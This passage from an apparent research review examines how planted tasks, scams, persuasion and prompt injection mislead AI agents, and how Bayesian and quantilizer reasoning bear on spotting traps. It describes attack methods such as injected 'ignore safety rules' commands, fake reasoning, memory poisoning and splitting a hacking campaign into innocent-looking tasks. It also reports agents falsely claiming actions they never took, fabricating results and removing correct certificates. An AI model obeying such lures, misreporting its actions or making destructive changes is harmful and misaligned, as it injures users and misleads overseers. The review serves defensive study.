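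The benchmark also counts ungrounded action claims, in which an agent says it has done something, such as phoning the police, without calling the tool that would do it. A model counted these claims, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. Across the 160 Chinese tasks, GPT-6 made 54 such claims, Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 and Gemini 3.1 made 287.

He and colleagues argue that much of the apparent safety of models like Opus 4.6 consists of these claims. The count alone doesn't establish that. Falsely telling a scammer that the money is on its way doesn't harm the user and may even stall the scam. The danger is that the agent might tell its own user the same thing, and that an operator reading the transcript might believe a check took place.

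Adding a safety prompt had uneven effects. The prompt had five rules, such as verifying the requester before any transfer and not letting urgency override checks. In Chinese, it cut attack success on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, and on GLM-5 from 61.8% to 36.9%. False claims of action fell from 64 to 52 for GPT-5.4 but rose from 187 to 221 for GLM-5. The researchers interpret the rise as GLM-5 claiming to act safely instead of using its tools. But GLM-5 also did more real checking, as the share of claims it checked rose from 15.3% to 31.8%.

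On honest requests, the prompt worked better for GLM-5 than for GPT-5.4. With the prompt, GLM-5 completed 90.0% of honest requests in Chinese, slightly fewer than without it, but checked first in 82.5% of cases, up from 10.0%. GPT-5.4 completed no more than it had without the prompt and refused 55.0%.

The researchers also ran every scam with commands added to the messages, such as an order to ignore safety rules and send the money. This raised attack success on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8% in Chinese, and on GPT-6 from 16.9% to 42.5%. Even with the safety prompt, the attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.4 45.0% of the time. On Claude Opus 4.6, attack success fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the commands alerted it to the attack.

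### Changing one cue at a time

Scams and adapted emails combine many cues. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) separated them by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a particular principle of persuasion and one without it. In 126,000 conversations, the prompts asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs. Across all seven principles, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

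| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (a milder related request comes first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity, such as family) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (other people do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (including time pressure) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

Commitment had the largest effect here too. A simpler explanation for part of that effect may be that models tend to continue a pattern in the conversation, and the persuasive version included the model's own answer to a similar question. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other experiments in which escalation from harmless to harmful requests succeeded in 84% to 94% of cases on average.

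The researchers warn against treating the table as a ranking, since the effect of a principle depended heavily on how they worded it. The middle column supports this warning. The control prompts all asked for the same thing without the persuasion, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. Changes in the scenario that nobody intended as persuasion could matter more than most of the principles did.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that newer models appear harder to sway than GPT-4o mini, whose compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1% under persuasion in an earlier study. The comparison is weak evidence of progress because GPT-4o mini was smaller and did not reason before answering, and Meincke and colleagues note that the earlier study also used an easier request. In their experiment, the user tried to persuade the model to break its own rules, whereas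 in an attack on an agent, the planted task comes from someone with no authority over the agent.

Boots tested that situation in the briefing experiment. One small model made more than twice as many unauthorised requests when another agent cited an earlier agreement. Citing the agreement turned an acceptable response into an unauthorised request in 32 of the 60 matched pairs, and it never did the reverse. Both versions of the exchange contained the agreement, so this is better evidence than the drug experiment that citing it made the difference.

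In a control condition with no earlier agreement, the agent made an unauthorised request in all 60 cases. It therefore behaved better when there was an agreement, as long as the other agent did not invoke it. The agreement's wording may explain this, since the agent had promised to obtain a separate review and to mark claims as verified only with supporting records. The promise may have reminded the agent of its limits, while the other agent's appeal to it made continuing seem like an obligation. Boots cautions that the control condition changes too much of the conversation to isolate a cause.

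The same experiments could not show whether claiming authority makes a difference. Without permission to publish, the agent made an unauthorised request every time, whether or not the other agent claimed an official role, so the claim could not raise the rate any further. In a separate comparison, showing the agent where a report's claims came from raised unauthorised requests from 47.5% to 76.3%. Accurate information about sources can apparently work as a plausibility cue too, although Boots did not test why.

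### Does clarity alone make a difference?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of how clear or how easy the malicious request is. The closest test of clarity is in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that make an agent store false information it will rely on later. It kept the attacker's aim the same and tested five kinds of wording, each in four formats.

| Wording | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
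|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to save | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent, authoritative command | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Request to remember | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Brief note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Indirect phrasing | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

A plain request that matched what the agent's memory tool does was enough to get the agent to act. Urgency and authority didn't help, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 they seem to have reduced success. The format around the wording mattered much less than the wording itself.

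This supports the idea that attackers benefit from naming a definite action, but the weakest wordings may have failed because the agent did not recognize a passing remark as a request. A better test would compare two clear requests, one that gives exact details and one that leaves the agent to work them out. The result also may not carry over to payments, because saving a note is a routine action that looks harmless at the time.

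The closest evidence on whether ease sways agents still comes from Xu and colleagues, who removed the shortcut from an attack that had several other cues. An experiment could settle the question by changing only the number of steps the agent must take, with the wording and the harm kept the same.

### What a large competition shows about models and strategies

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition that tested many more attacks than any of these studies. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in its answer to the user. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. A model's company and training predicted its resistance better than its general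 capability did. The correlation between resistance and scores on a difficult science test was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. They succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, up from 0.5% in the competition, and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks that had originally succeeded on Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on other models, while those that had succeeded on Qwen never worked on Opus. An attacker who can defeat a strong model can therefore probably reuse the attack on weaker ones.

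The most successful strategy was inserting fake reasoning that looked like the agent's own thoughts, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the agent to stop thinking critically worked in 4.1%, and promising rewards or punishments worked in 4.0%. About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, so no strategy stood out by much. A typical attempt also combined about four strategies, and the organisers had turned off reasoning for most models, which may have made the fake reasoning more convincing.

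The competition can't show whether a closer fit with the agent's work would have made the attacks more successful. Every harmful action was related to what the agent was already doing, and the organisers left testing different degrees of relatedness to future research.

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a substantial risk. A 0.5% rate would give a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some scenarios are harder than others. On Claude Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

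### Why these rates cannot be ranked together

GPT-5.4's results varied widely across several of these tests. It complied with none of the old phishing emails and 9% of those adapted to it. It fell for 18.1% of the Chinese scams, 43.1% of the English ones and 68.8% of the Chinese ones with added commands. It also saved false information in response to 97.5% of explicit requests. None of these figures measures how often the model is fooled in general, and comparing one of them with another model's result from a different test would be misleading.

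The tests calculate their rates differently. The competition divides by every attempt, including failed drafts, while *SEA* divides by whole conversations, in which the scammer may ask for money several times. Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose drugs that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so their 35.3% baseline reflects that choice. The tests also define success differently. A draft reply containing a password counts in one, while another requires a completed payment.

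Small changes in the set-up can matter more than differences between models. Sehwag and colleagues saw this when they moved the same malicious instructions from a tool result to the answer to a question the agent had asked. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, succeeded 60% of the time in the first tool result and never in the fourth or fifth.

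An attack can also be tuned to particular models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, but warns against using the results to compare models because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models. A Claude model might therefore look weaker than a rival that Shade wasn't trained against.

Comparing models within a single test is safer, but the ranking can still depend on the attack. GPT-5.4 resisted Chinese scams better than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but worse once the scammer added commands. None of these studies covers the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in November 2026. The newest model in *SEA*, GPT-6, did best on the Chinese scams but checked few claims. The researchers gave it no honest requests, so the results don't show whether it could tell those from scams.

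## Could planted tasks draw agents into catastrophic harm?

No known planted task has led an AI agent to cause a catastrophe, meaning many deaths or the collapse of a service that large numbers of people depend on. In most of the attacks described so far, one person or company would lose some money or data. Deceived agents could plausibly do much more damage if an attacker split a harmful project into innocent-looking jobs, used one lure on many similar agents, or invented an emergency that prompted an agent to take drastic action on its own. There are precedents for splitting up a project this way, mostly involving people but in one case an AI model. The evidence for the other two methods comes mainly from experiments, and it is still conjecture that any of the three could end in catastrophe.

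### People who carried out part of a plot

In February 2017, two women smeared VX, a nerve agent, on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur, killing him. According to DW, the women said they had taken money to perform what they thought was a prank for a reality TV show. Prosecutors accused them of plotting with four North Koreans, who fled Malaysia soon afterwards. One of the women, Siti Aisyah, spent two years in custody before prosecutors dropped the murder charge (Euronews, 2019). The other, Doan Thi Huong, pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing harm by dangerous means and left prison early (Malay Mail, 2019). Neither outcome settled whether the women believed it was a prank. If they did, they knew what they were physically doing, and the organisers had misled them only about the substance and the purpose.

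Recruiters for sabotage in Europe also rely on people who know little about the wider plan. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part. About 95% of them were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and most did it for money. Recruiters often started with a very small payment for a simple task, then raised the pay as the tasks became more serious, sometimes as far as arson or explosives. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from a British defence think tank, describes researchers who posed as recruits on the messaging app Telegram. The recruiters asked for little more than a copy of a passport, then sent a list of tasks to choose from.

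Many of these recruits were only partly deceived. Young recruits often didn't know who the real client was, but anyone paid to set fire to a shop knows it is a crime. ICCT identified 26 people who openly supported the Kremlin, and all but one knew whom they were working for. Dividing the work seems to have hidden the client and the overall aim from recruits more often than it hid the harm in the act itself.

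A plot to send incendiary parcels through courier companies in July 2024 included jobs that could have looked harmless. *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, reports that one parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport shortly before staff would have loaded it onto an aircraft. Two more caught fire in Britain and Poland, and the authorities seized a fourth intact. Investigators identified 22 suspects, who they believe worked for Russian military intelligence. The organisers recruited people through a messaging service and divided the tasks among them. *Trial of five men accused of sending exploding parcels for Russia starts* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that a court in Vilnius began trying five of the accused in April. Russia denies involvement.

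*Crossing NATO Lines*, by Flis, Gielewska and colleagues, traces the package between the Baltic states and Poland. Some people only drove it from one city to another, while others armed the devices or posted the parcels. One driver says he thought he was delivering massage pillows as a favour to a friend. His account is open to doubt, since police searching his home found a gun with its serial number filed off. But the plot would have worked just as well with a driver who had no criminal intent.

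The closest human parallel to an agent's work is a fake job interview for software developers. Microsoft (2026) has followed a campaign, active since at least December 2022, in which attackers pose as recruiters, discuss technical subjects with a candidate and set a coding assignment that requires running malicious software. Such tests normally involve running unfamiliar code, so the request does not stand out.

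A developer who falls for this can spread the malware to others. In March 2026, the security company Trend Micro found more than 750 infected code repositories while tracking a North Korea-aligned group that uses the same kind of lure. Some belonged to established organisations, such as the database company DataStax. Anyone who reuses code from an infected project may be exposed, even though the developer who passed it on meant no harm.

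### Dividing the work between agents

Attackers have divided up tasks and described them falsely to an AI model too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that its coding agent, Claude Code, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

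Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers split the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. They also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity companies and were testing defences. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

The attackers were Claude's users, so they did not have to plant anything in content that someone else's agent would read. The campaign shows that a well-trained model will do parts of a harmful project when its user misdescribes them. An outsider would find it harder to do the same with other people's agents, because each piece would have to reach an agent with the right access at the right time. There is no known example of a large project carried out this way.

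Claude's errors also limited the campaign. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. The activity was so persistent that Anthropic eventually detected it, which was possible because every piece ran on Anthropic's own systems. Spreading the pieces across several companies' models would make the overall pattern harder for any one company to see, but the attacker would have to coordinate more systems.

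Even an agent that could discover the purpose of a task may not look for it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where carrying out the user's request would cause harm. In one version, the evidence of harm was in an email that the agents did not need to open to finish the task. One agent never opened the email and committed the harm in 98.7% of runs. Another opened it in 6% of runs and committed the harm in 92.7%. In eight of the nine runs where an agent opened the email, it stopped.

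Looking further would not reliably prevent the harm. When the evidence was placed where both agents always saw it, they still committed the harm in 56% to 87% of runs, depending on the agent and how the evidence appeared. The same agents stopped when the user had stated the harm outright and the screen then confirmed it. An attacker may therefore not need to hide a task's purpose completely, as long as the request itself does not mention it.

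A divided project does have more places to fail. If it needs k jobs, and each succeeds with probability q independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

q^k.

With ten jobs and a 50% chance for each, that is about one in a thousand. If the attacker can try each job up to r times, the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − q)^r)^k.

With five tries at each job, it rises to about 73%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that attackers lose little when an attempt fails and that nobody is alerted. That can be true for a while. In the parcel plot, according to Flis and colleagues, the first attempt failed because one recruit could not find the address, and the organisers tried again about three weeks later. But every retry gives someone another chance to notice, as the hackers using Claude found.

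### One lure that works on many agents

Copies of one model have the same training, so a lure that fools one copy is likely to fool others doing similar work. The same lure may also work on other companies' models, because models from different companies showed similar preferences between questions and shared some weaknesses in the public competition.

An average success rate hides this risk. Suppose that N agents meet the same lure, that each has a probability p of acting on it, and that ρ is the correlation between any two agents' outcomes. A correlation of 0 means that the agents fail independently, and 1 means that they all act alike. The expected number of agents that fall for the lure is Np whatever the correlation, but the variance of that number is

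N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

With 10,000 agents and a success rate of 0.5%, the attacker would fool 50 agents on average. If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation is about seven, so the number fooled will almost always be between 30 and 70. If the correlation between their failures is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 223. Since the number can't fall below zero, most lures would then fool few agents or none, and an occasional one would fool hundreds or more.

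An attacker who can get access to the model the target agents use can also test draft lures in private and publish only the one that works.

A lure that fools one copy of a model may not fool another, because copies work under different instructions, with different tools and permissions, and small changes of this kind have had large effects on attack success in tests. The lure would also have to appear somewhere that many agents look, such as a widely used code package or a popular tool listing. The similarity between copies helps defenders too, since a developer who learns of a lure can update every copy of its model at once. One lure could plausibly fool thousands of agents, but perhaps only a small fraction of them would have access to anything important.

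### When deceived agents mislead others

A false claim can reach agents that never saw the original lure, because agents often rely on one another's reports. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested this with twelve agents that worked together on short briefings about fictional events or resources. All ran on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Some did research, and others verified claims, published reports or decided what to do. A separate attacker agent wrote three misleading reports, which were given to one of the research agents.

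Across 30 such networks, 40% of the other agents then verified a claim without proper evidence or requested an action that nobody had approved. In 70 trials without an attack, only 38 networks met the standard for completing the task safely, so the agents were already unreliable and the attack did not cause all of these failures.

The results did not support two of Boots's predictions about how deception spreads. Letting agents publish reports for others to read did not increase the share that went wrong, although agents could also pass material along privately in both versions. The number of publishers repeating a claim also made little difference, because a single unsupported source was usually enough. Agents verified the claim without support in 75.0% of cases when one publisher made it and in 78.3% when several did, a difference that could easily be chance.

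Correcting the original reports did not fully undo the damage. After every agent received a warning about them, 14.4% of the agents' decisions were still invalid. When the warning also listed later reports that had relied on the false ones, the figure fell to 8.1%. The agents responsible for final decisions still requested unapproved actions in every network that had started with misleading reports, so correcting an agent's facts may leave its unauthorised behaviour unchanged. An external gateway, which compared each request with the permissions actually granted, blocked all of these actions. Boots built the simulated gateway to block unapproved actions, so the experiment does not show how well a real one would withstand attack.

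Agents built on different models can share a mistake too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list that did not exist. An agent running Claude Sonnet then created an empty file for it, and the other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Each agent lost more than eight hours before a person intervened. No attacker was involved and the agents wasted only time, but an attacker could start a false belief in the same way.

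### Invented emergencies

Some agents act against apparent wrongdoing without being asked. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) notes that the tests SnitchBench and WhistleBench measure how readily agents report evidence of serious harm to outsiders such as the authorities or the press. An agent that sends a report in these tests has acted on fabricated evidence, even though the testers wanted to learn how it would respond to a real crime.

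Outside a test, an attacker could use the same tendency to make an agent accuse an innocent person, lock employees out of their accounts or shut down a service. The agent would act because of its concern about harm, so the attacker would not have to persuade it to ignore that concern. The attacker could also make the supposed emergency more serious with no extra effort. A frightening message is not in itself evidence that the danger is real, though how the size of a possible harm should change an agent's willingness to act is a separate question.

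The closest experiment concerns false blame for a fault, which often calls for urgent repairs. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave agents 365 tasks in which they either completed work correctly or took over correct work from an earlier session. A message then falsely blamed the work for a later problem. The agents had records explaining why the work was right, but they could not reach the outside systems containing the facts that would settle the matter. The safe response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

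In one case, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault and asks the agent to sort it out. The agent finds that it has no replacement certificate and recognises that removing the existing one would break secure connections to the site, but removes it anyway. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed 60 connection attempts, which all succeeded with the certificate in place and all failed without it.

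Of the 14 models tested, MiniMax-M2.7 damaged correct work most often, in 60.06% of runs. A run counted if even one of the later events that depended on the work failed, so the figure includes partial damage. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make the harmful change, while stronger models often found the evidence that the work was correct but still damaged it. Pressure from someone in authority and false information in a project's standing instructions were among the riskiest conditions.

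The accusations contained no instructions for fixing the problem, so the agents chose the destructive repairs themselves. This makes the experiment better evidence about invented emergencies than a test in which the attacker names the harmful action. But the tasks were ordinary office and software work, and an agent that removes a certificate may be less willing to disconnect a hospital's network. Mao and colleagues also found that the same model behaved differently when run by different software, and that a programmed check on the agent's actions cut the damage by 74%. That check used signals from the benchmark, so it may work less well elsewhere.

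More evidence helps only if the attacker does not control it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that attackers can poison the data an AI system summarizes, or behave in ways that look harmless in the records the system collects. A log doesn't show why the recorded events happened or what it left out. An agent that checks a false alarm against a second log written by the same attacker will become more confident in its mistake.

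### Agents in high-stakes posts

The damage from any of these attacks depends on what the deceived agent can do. An agent that defends an organisation's computers needs broad access to them and has to examine material from attackers, so it is a useful target and easy to reach.

In a 2026 brief from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf describe an attack on agents that check code for security problems. They asked popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted collection of code. Instructions hidden in the collection led the agents to run malicious code on the user's own machine, and the agents' existing safeguards did not prevent it. Checking unfamiliar code before using it is normally a precaution, but here it gave the attacker access to the machine.

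The institute concludes that organisations should not use such agents for national security, critical infrastructure or other safety-critical work. Like David C, it attributes the problem to the design of language models, and argues that developers cannot fix it within the models. It also doubts that human approval would be enough, since people who must approve many actions under time pressure may stop examining them closely.

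A proof of concept shows that an attack can work, but not how often it would succeed or what it would achieve against a well-defended system. If an agent examines code on an isolated machine, with no passwords or connection to other systems, an attacker could take over that machine without endangering anything else. Many useful jobs need more access. A security agent that can disconnect computers when it detects an intrusion could also be tricked into disconnecting them by a faked one, and if the same product protected many organisations, one false alarm might affect them all. Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack.

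### Why the damage has been limited so far

Most planted tasks will probably never lead to anything like a catastrophe. Most attempts in the public competition failed, and OpenAI says most attempts against its own products fail too. Even the well-resourced hackers who used Claude broke into only a few of their targets.

Permissions can also limit what a successful attack achieves. In Boots's experiment, the agents kept asking to do things they were not allowed to do, and none of these requests succeeded. But an agent, like Hardy's compiler, can also cause harm with access it legitimately holds. A limit on payments can stop an agent from emptying a company's account, but an agent that controls a power station must be able to change how the station runs, and no permission setting can block every harmful change without also blocking necessary ones.

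The known losses from deceived agents have been far from catastrophic. They include stolen data, a few break-ins and a good deal of wasted effort. No reliable public total seems to exist, and some victims may not realise that an agent was involved. But an attack that killed many people or shut down an essential service would be hard to miss.

The absence of catastrophes so far is partly reassuring and partly due to luck and limited access. The European sabotage campaign went through scores of small, cheap incidents before the parcel fires of 2024. According to Flis and colleagues, the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service told parliament that the flight would have ended in disaster if the parcel at Leipzig had ignited in the air. Past losses from deceived agents occurred when few agents controlled anything that could kill people, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if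 organisations gave agents that kind of control.

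## Is an unusually clear or easy task evidence of a trap?

A clear or easy task is evidence of a trap only if planted tasks are clear or easy more often than legitimate ones. Even then, most such tasks may be legitimate, and whether the agent should act depends on what it could gain or lose. Suspicion is easier to justify when an agent picks the most attractive task from a large pool, because a single planted task designed to stand out can be chosen far more often than it would be at random.

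### How clarity changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is simplest when written in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, set it out for doctors who have just received a test result:

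odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Before an agent looks at a task, the odds that it is a trap come from the base rate, which is the share of the tasks the agent meets that are planted. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a feature appears in planted tasks as in honest ones. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of a trap, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

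Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of tasks are planted, and that 90% of planted tasks and 30% of honest ones are clear. Among 10,000 tasks, the agent would then meet these numbers:

| | Clear | Unclear | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
| Chance that a task is planted | 2.9% | 0.14% | 1% |

If 90% of planted tasks and 30% of honest tasks are clear, clarity triples the odds that a task is planted. If about 1% of all tasks are planted, a clear task is about 20 times as likely to be planted as an unclear one, but 97% of clear tasks are still honest.

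Nobody appears to have measured how often attacks are clearly worded compared with honest requests. Tests of attacks, such as *Hidden in Memory*, mostly measure how often a given wording succeeds. The success of explicit requests gives attackers a reason to write clearly, but it doesn't show how many of them do, or how often honest requests are clear.

Honest requests are often clear too. Accounting software produces invoices in a fixed format, and people who want a job done well tend to explain it. If 90% of honest tasks of some kind are clear, then under the figures above, clarity is no evidence of a trap. For crude mass phishing the ratio could fall below 1, since careless phishers make the spelling mistakes that NIST's scale counts as cues.

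The base rate of planted tasks can matter much more than clarity. Suppose planted tasks are three times as likely as genuine ones to be clear. If 5% of the tasks in emails from strangers are planted, a clear one has a 13.6% chance of being a trap. If only 0.01% of the tasks in the principal's own messages are planted, the chance is 0.03%. An agent that can reliably tell where a task came from therefore learns more from its source than from how clearly it is written.

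### When the benefit outweighs the risk

A 2.9% chance of a trap may be too high for a bank transfer and trivial for a restaurant search. Let p be the probability that the task is planted, B the benefit of doing it if it is honest, and H the harm of doing it if it is planted. Acting is better than declining when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which is the same as

p / (1 − p) < B / H.

The agent should act when the odds of a trap are below the benefit divided by the harm. Two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out the same kind of threshold in the 1970s for deciding whether to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis.

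With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 50, the agent should decline a task if the odds of a trap exceed 0.02. The odds are 0.030 for a clear task and 0.0014 for an unclear one, so the agent should decline the clear task and accept the unclear one. An agent that ignored clarity would accept both, because the overall odds are 0.010.

Declining every clear task is an inefficient way to avoid traps. Over the 10,000 tasks, it prevents 4,500 units of harm but gives up 2,970 units of benefit. The agent turns away 33 honest tasks for each trap it avoids, and its false positive rate, the share of honest tasks that it wrongly treats as attacks, is 30%. In signal detection theory, this agent would be described as using a weak measure of suspicion, the clarity of the task.

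The answer reverses if clear tasks are also more valuable, which they may well be, since an agent is more likely to do a well-specified job correctly. If clarity doubles the benefit of an honest task, the threshold for clear tasks rises to 0.04, and the agent should accept both kinds. Refusing the clear ones would give up 5,940 units of benefit to prevent 4,500 units of harm.

Using a single threshold for every task can mislead an agent, because a task's clarity can affect both the probability that it is a trap and the benefit or harm of doing it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the medical threshold formula assumes that the probabilities and values of outcomes are independent, and that doctors go wrong when they apply it to cases where they are not. An agent can handle this by judging a clear task by the benefit and harm of clear tasks.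 The harm might be greater for clear tasks, because an agent may carry out a precise malicious instruction more exactly than a vague one.

Agents will seldom know B and H. Nixon and colleagues suggest using the probability to work out how many times worse one error would have to be than the other to change the decision, then asking whether the real ratio could plausibly be that high. In one of their examples, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics are warranted only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. Nixon and colleagues judge that it would not be, and recommend waiting.

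By the same method, the agent should decline a clear task if the possible harm is more than 33 times the benefit, and an unclear one if it is more than 693 times. Clarity affects the decision only when the ratio is between those figures. A mistaken restaurant search is unlikely to do 33 times as much harm as a good one does good, so the agent can go ahead however clear the request is. Sending a company's payroll file to the wrong person could easily do more than 693 times as much harm as sending it to the right person does good, so the agent should decline even a vaguely worded request for it.

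### The most attractive of a hundred tasks

So far the agent has judged each task separately. An agent that instead compares many tasks and takes the best one will tend to pick a task that someone designed to win the comparison.

Suppose that an agent chooses from 100 tasks, of which 99 are honest and one is planted. Give each task a score for appeal between 0 and 1, and let the honest scores be spread evenly over that range. The agent picks the planted task only if all 99 honest ones score lower, so a planted task with score x wins with probability

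x^99.

A planted task with a score of 0.99 comes first about 37% of the time, and one with a score of 0.999 about 91%, although only 1% of the tasks are planted. Bayes' rule still applies, but the evidence is now that the task came first, which is much stronger evidence than its clarity. At a score of 0.99, the planted task is 58 times as likely to come first as any particular honest task.

To reach such a score, the attacker has to know what the agent finds appealing and how high the competing tasks score. In a pool of 1,000 tasks, a planted task scoring 0.99 would almost never win, and it would need 0.999 to get back to a 37% chance. The success of Mo and colleagues' malicious tool listings suggests that attackers can do this against some agents, at least when they know the agent's field and its other tools.

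The effect also depends on the agent choosing among options. An agent that works through every message in an inbox will reach the planted one whatever its score, so a high score gains the attacker nothing at that stage. Agents that choose one search result, code package or tool are more exposed.

### The optimizer's curse

The option that looks best tends to turn out worse than expected, even when nobody has rigged the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a decision-maker whose estimates are right on average but sometimes too high or too low. Picking the option with the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated, so the decision-maker will on average get less than estimated.

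If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest estimate looks 0.85 better than it is, on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explainer for general readers, gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options. The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and zero because of a simulation error.

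The remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what was known before. In the simplest case, true values vary around an average m with variance s², and the estimates have error variance e². Then

adjusted estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m).

If tasks are worth 10 on average and s equals e, a task that looks worth 20 is probably worth about 15. Smith and Winkler call this sort of adjustment "disciplined skepticism".

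This scepticism applies to the estimate, though, and often not to the choice. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, the adjustment shrinks them in the same proportion, so the option that looked best still does. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had studied the same effect independently, argues that the optimizer's decisions may be fine, but that it is a mistake to expect the advertised payoff.

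The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes turn out to contain 45 coins each, so the box with the exact label was the better choice. This gives an agent a reason to prefer a fairly good option from a source it knows over a slightly better-looking one from a source it doesn't.

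The winner's curse also affects AI systems. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on questions the model had never used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

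Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but over whole runs these did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. Being more reluctant to act on good-looking results therefore didn't help much, at least where the errors were accidental.

Traps differ from ordinary estimation errors because an attacker chooses the error. An honest estimate is off by a standard deviation or two, and with enough options to compare, the harm is mostly that the chosen option is less good than estimated. A planted task can look like the best in the pool and be by far the worst. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen without an attacker. A model produces one of three outputs. The first two each appear 49% of the time and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4,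 but it has a superficial feature that the scoring system rewards. The outputs score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. The scores are a reasonable guide to quality across the model's usual outputs, but a system that picks the highest-scoring output will always get the worst one.

### Choosing at random from the top tenth

One way to reduce this effect is to stop choosing the option that looks best. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a formal version called a quantilizer in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarized it shortly before publication. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps only the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random within that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities.

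If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, always taking the highest-ranked action.

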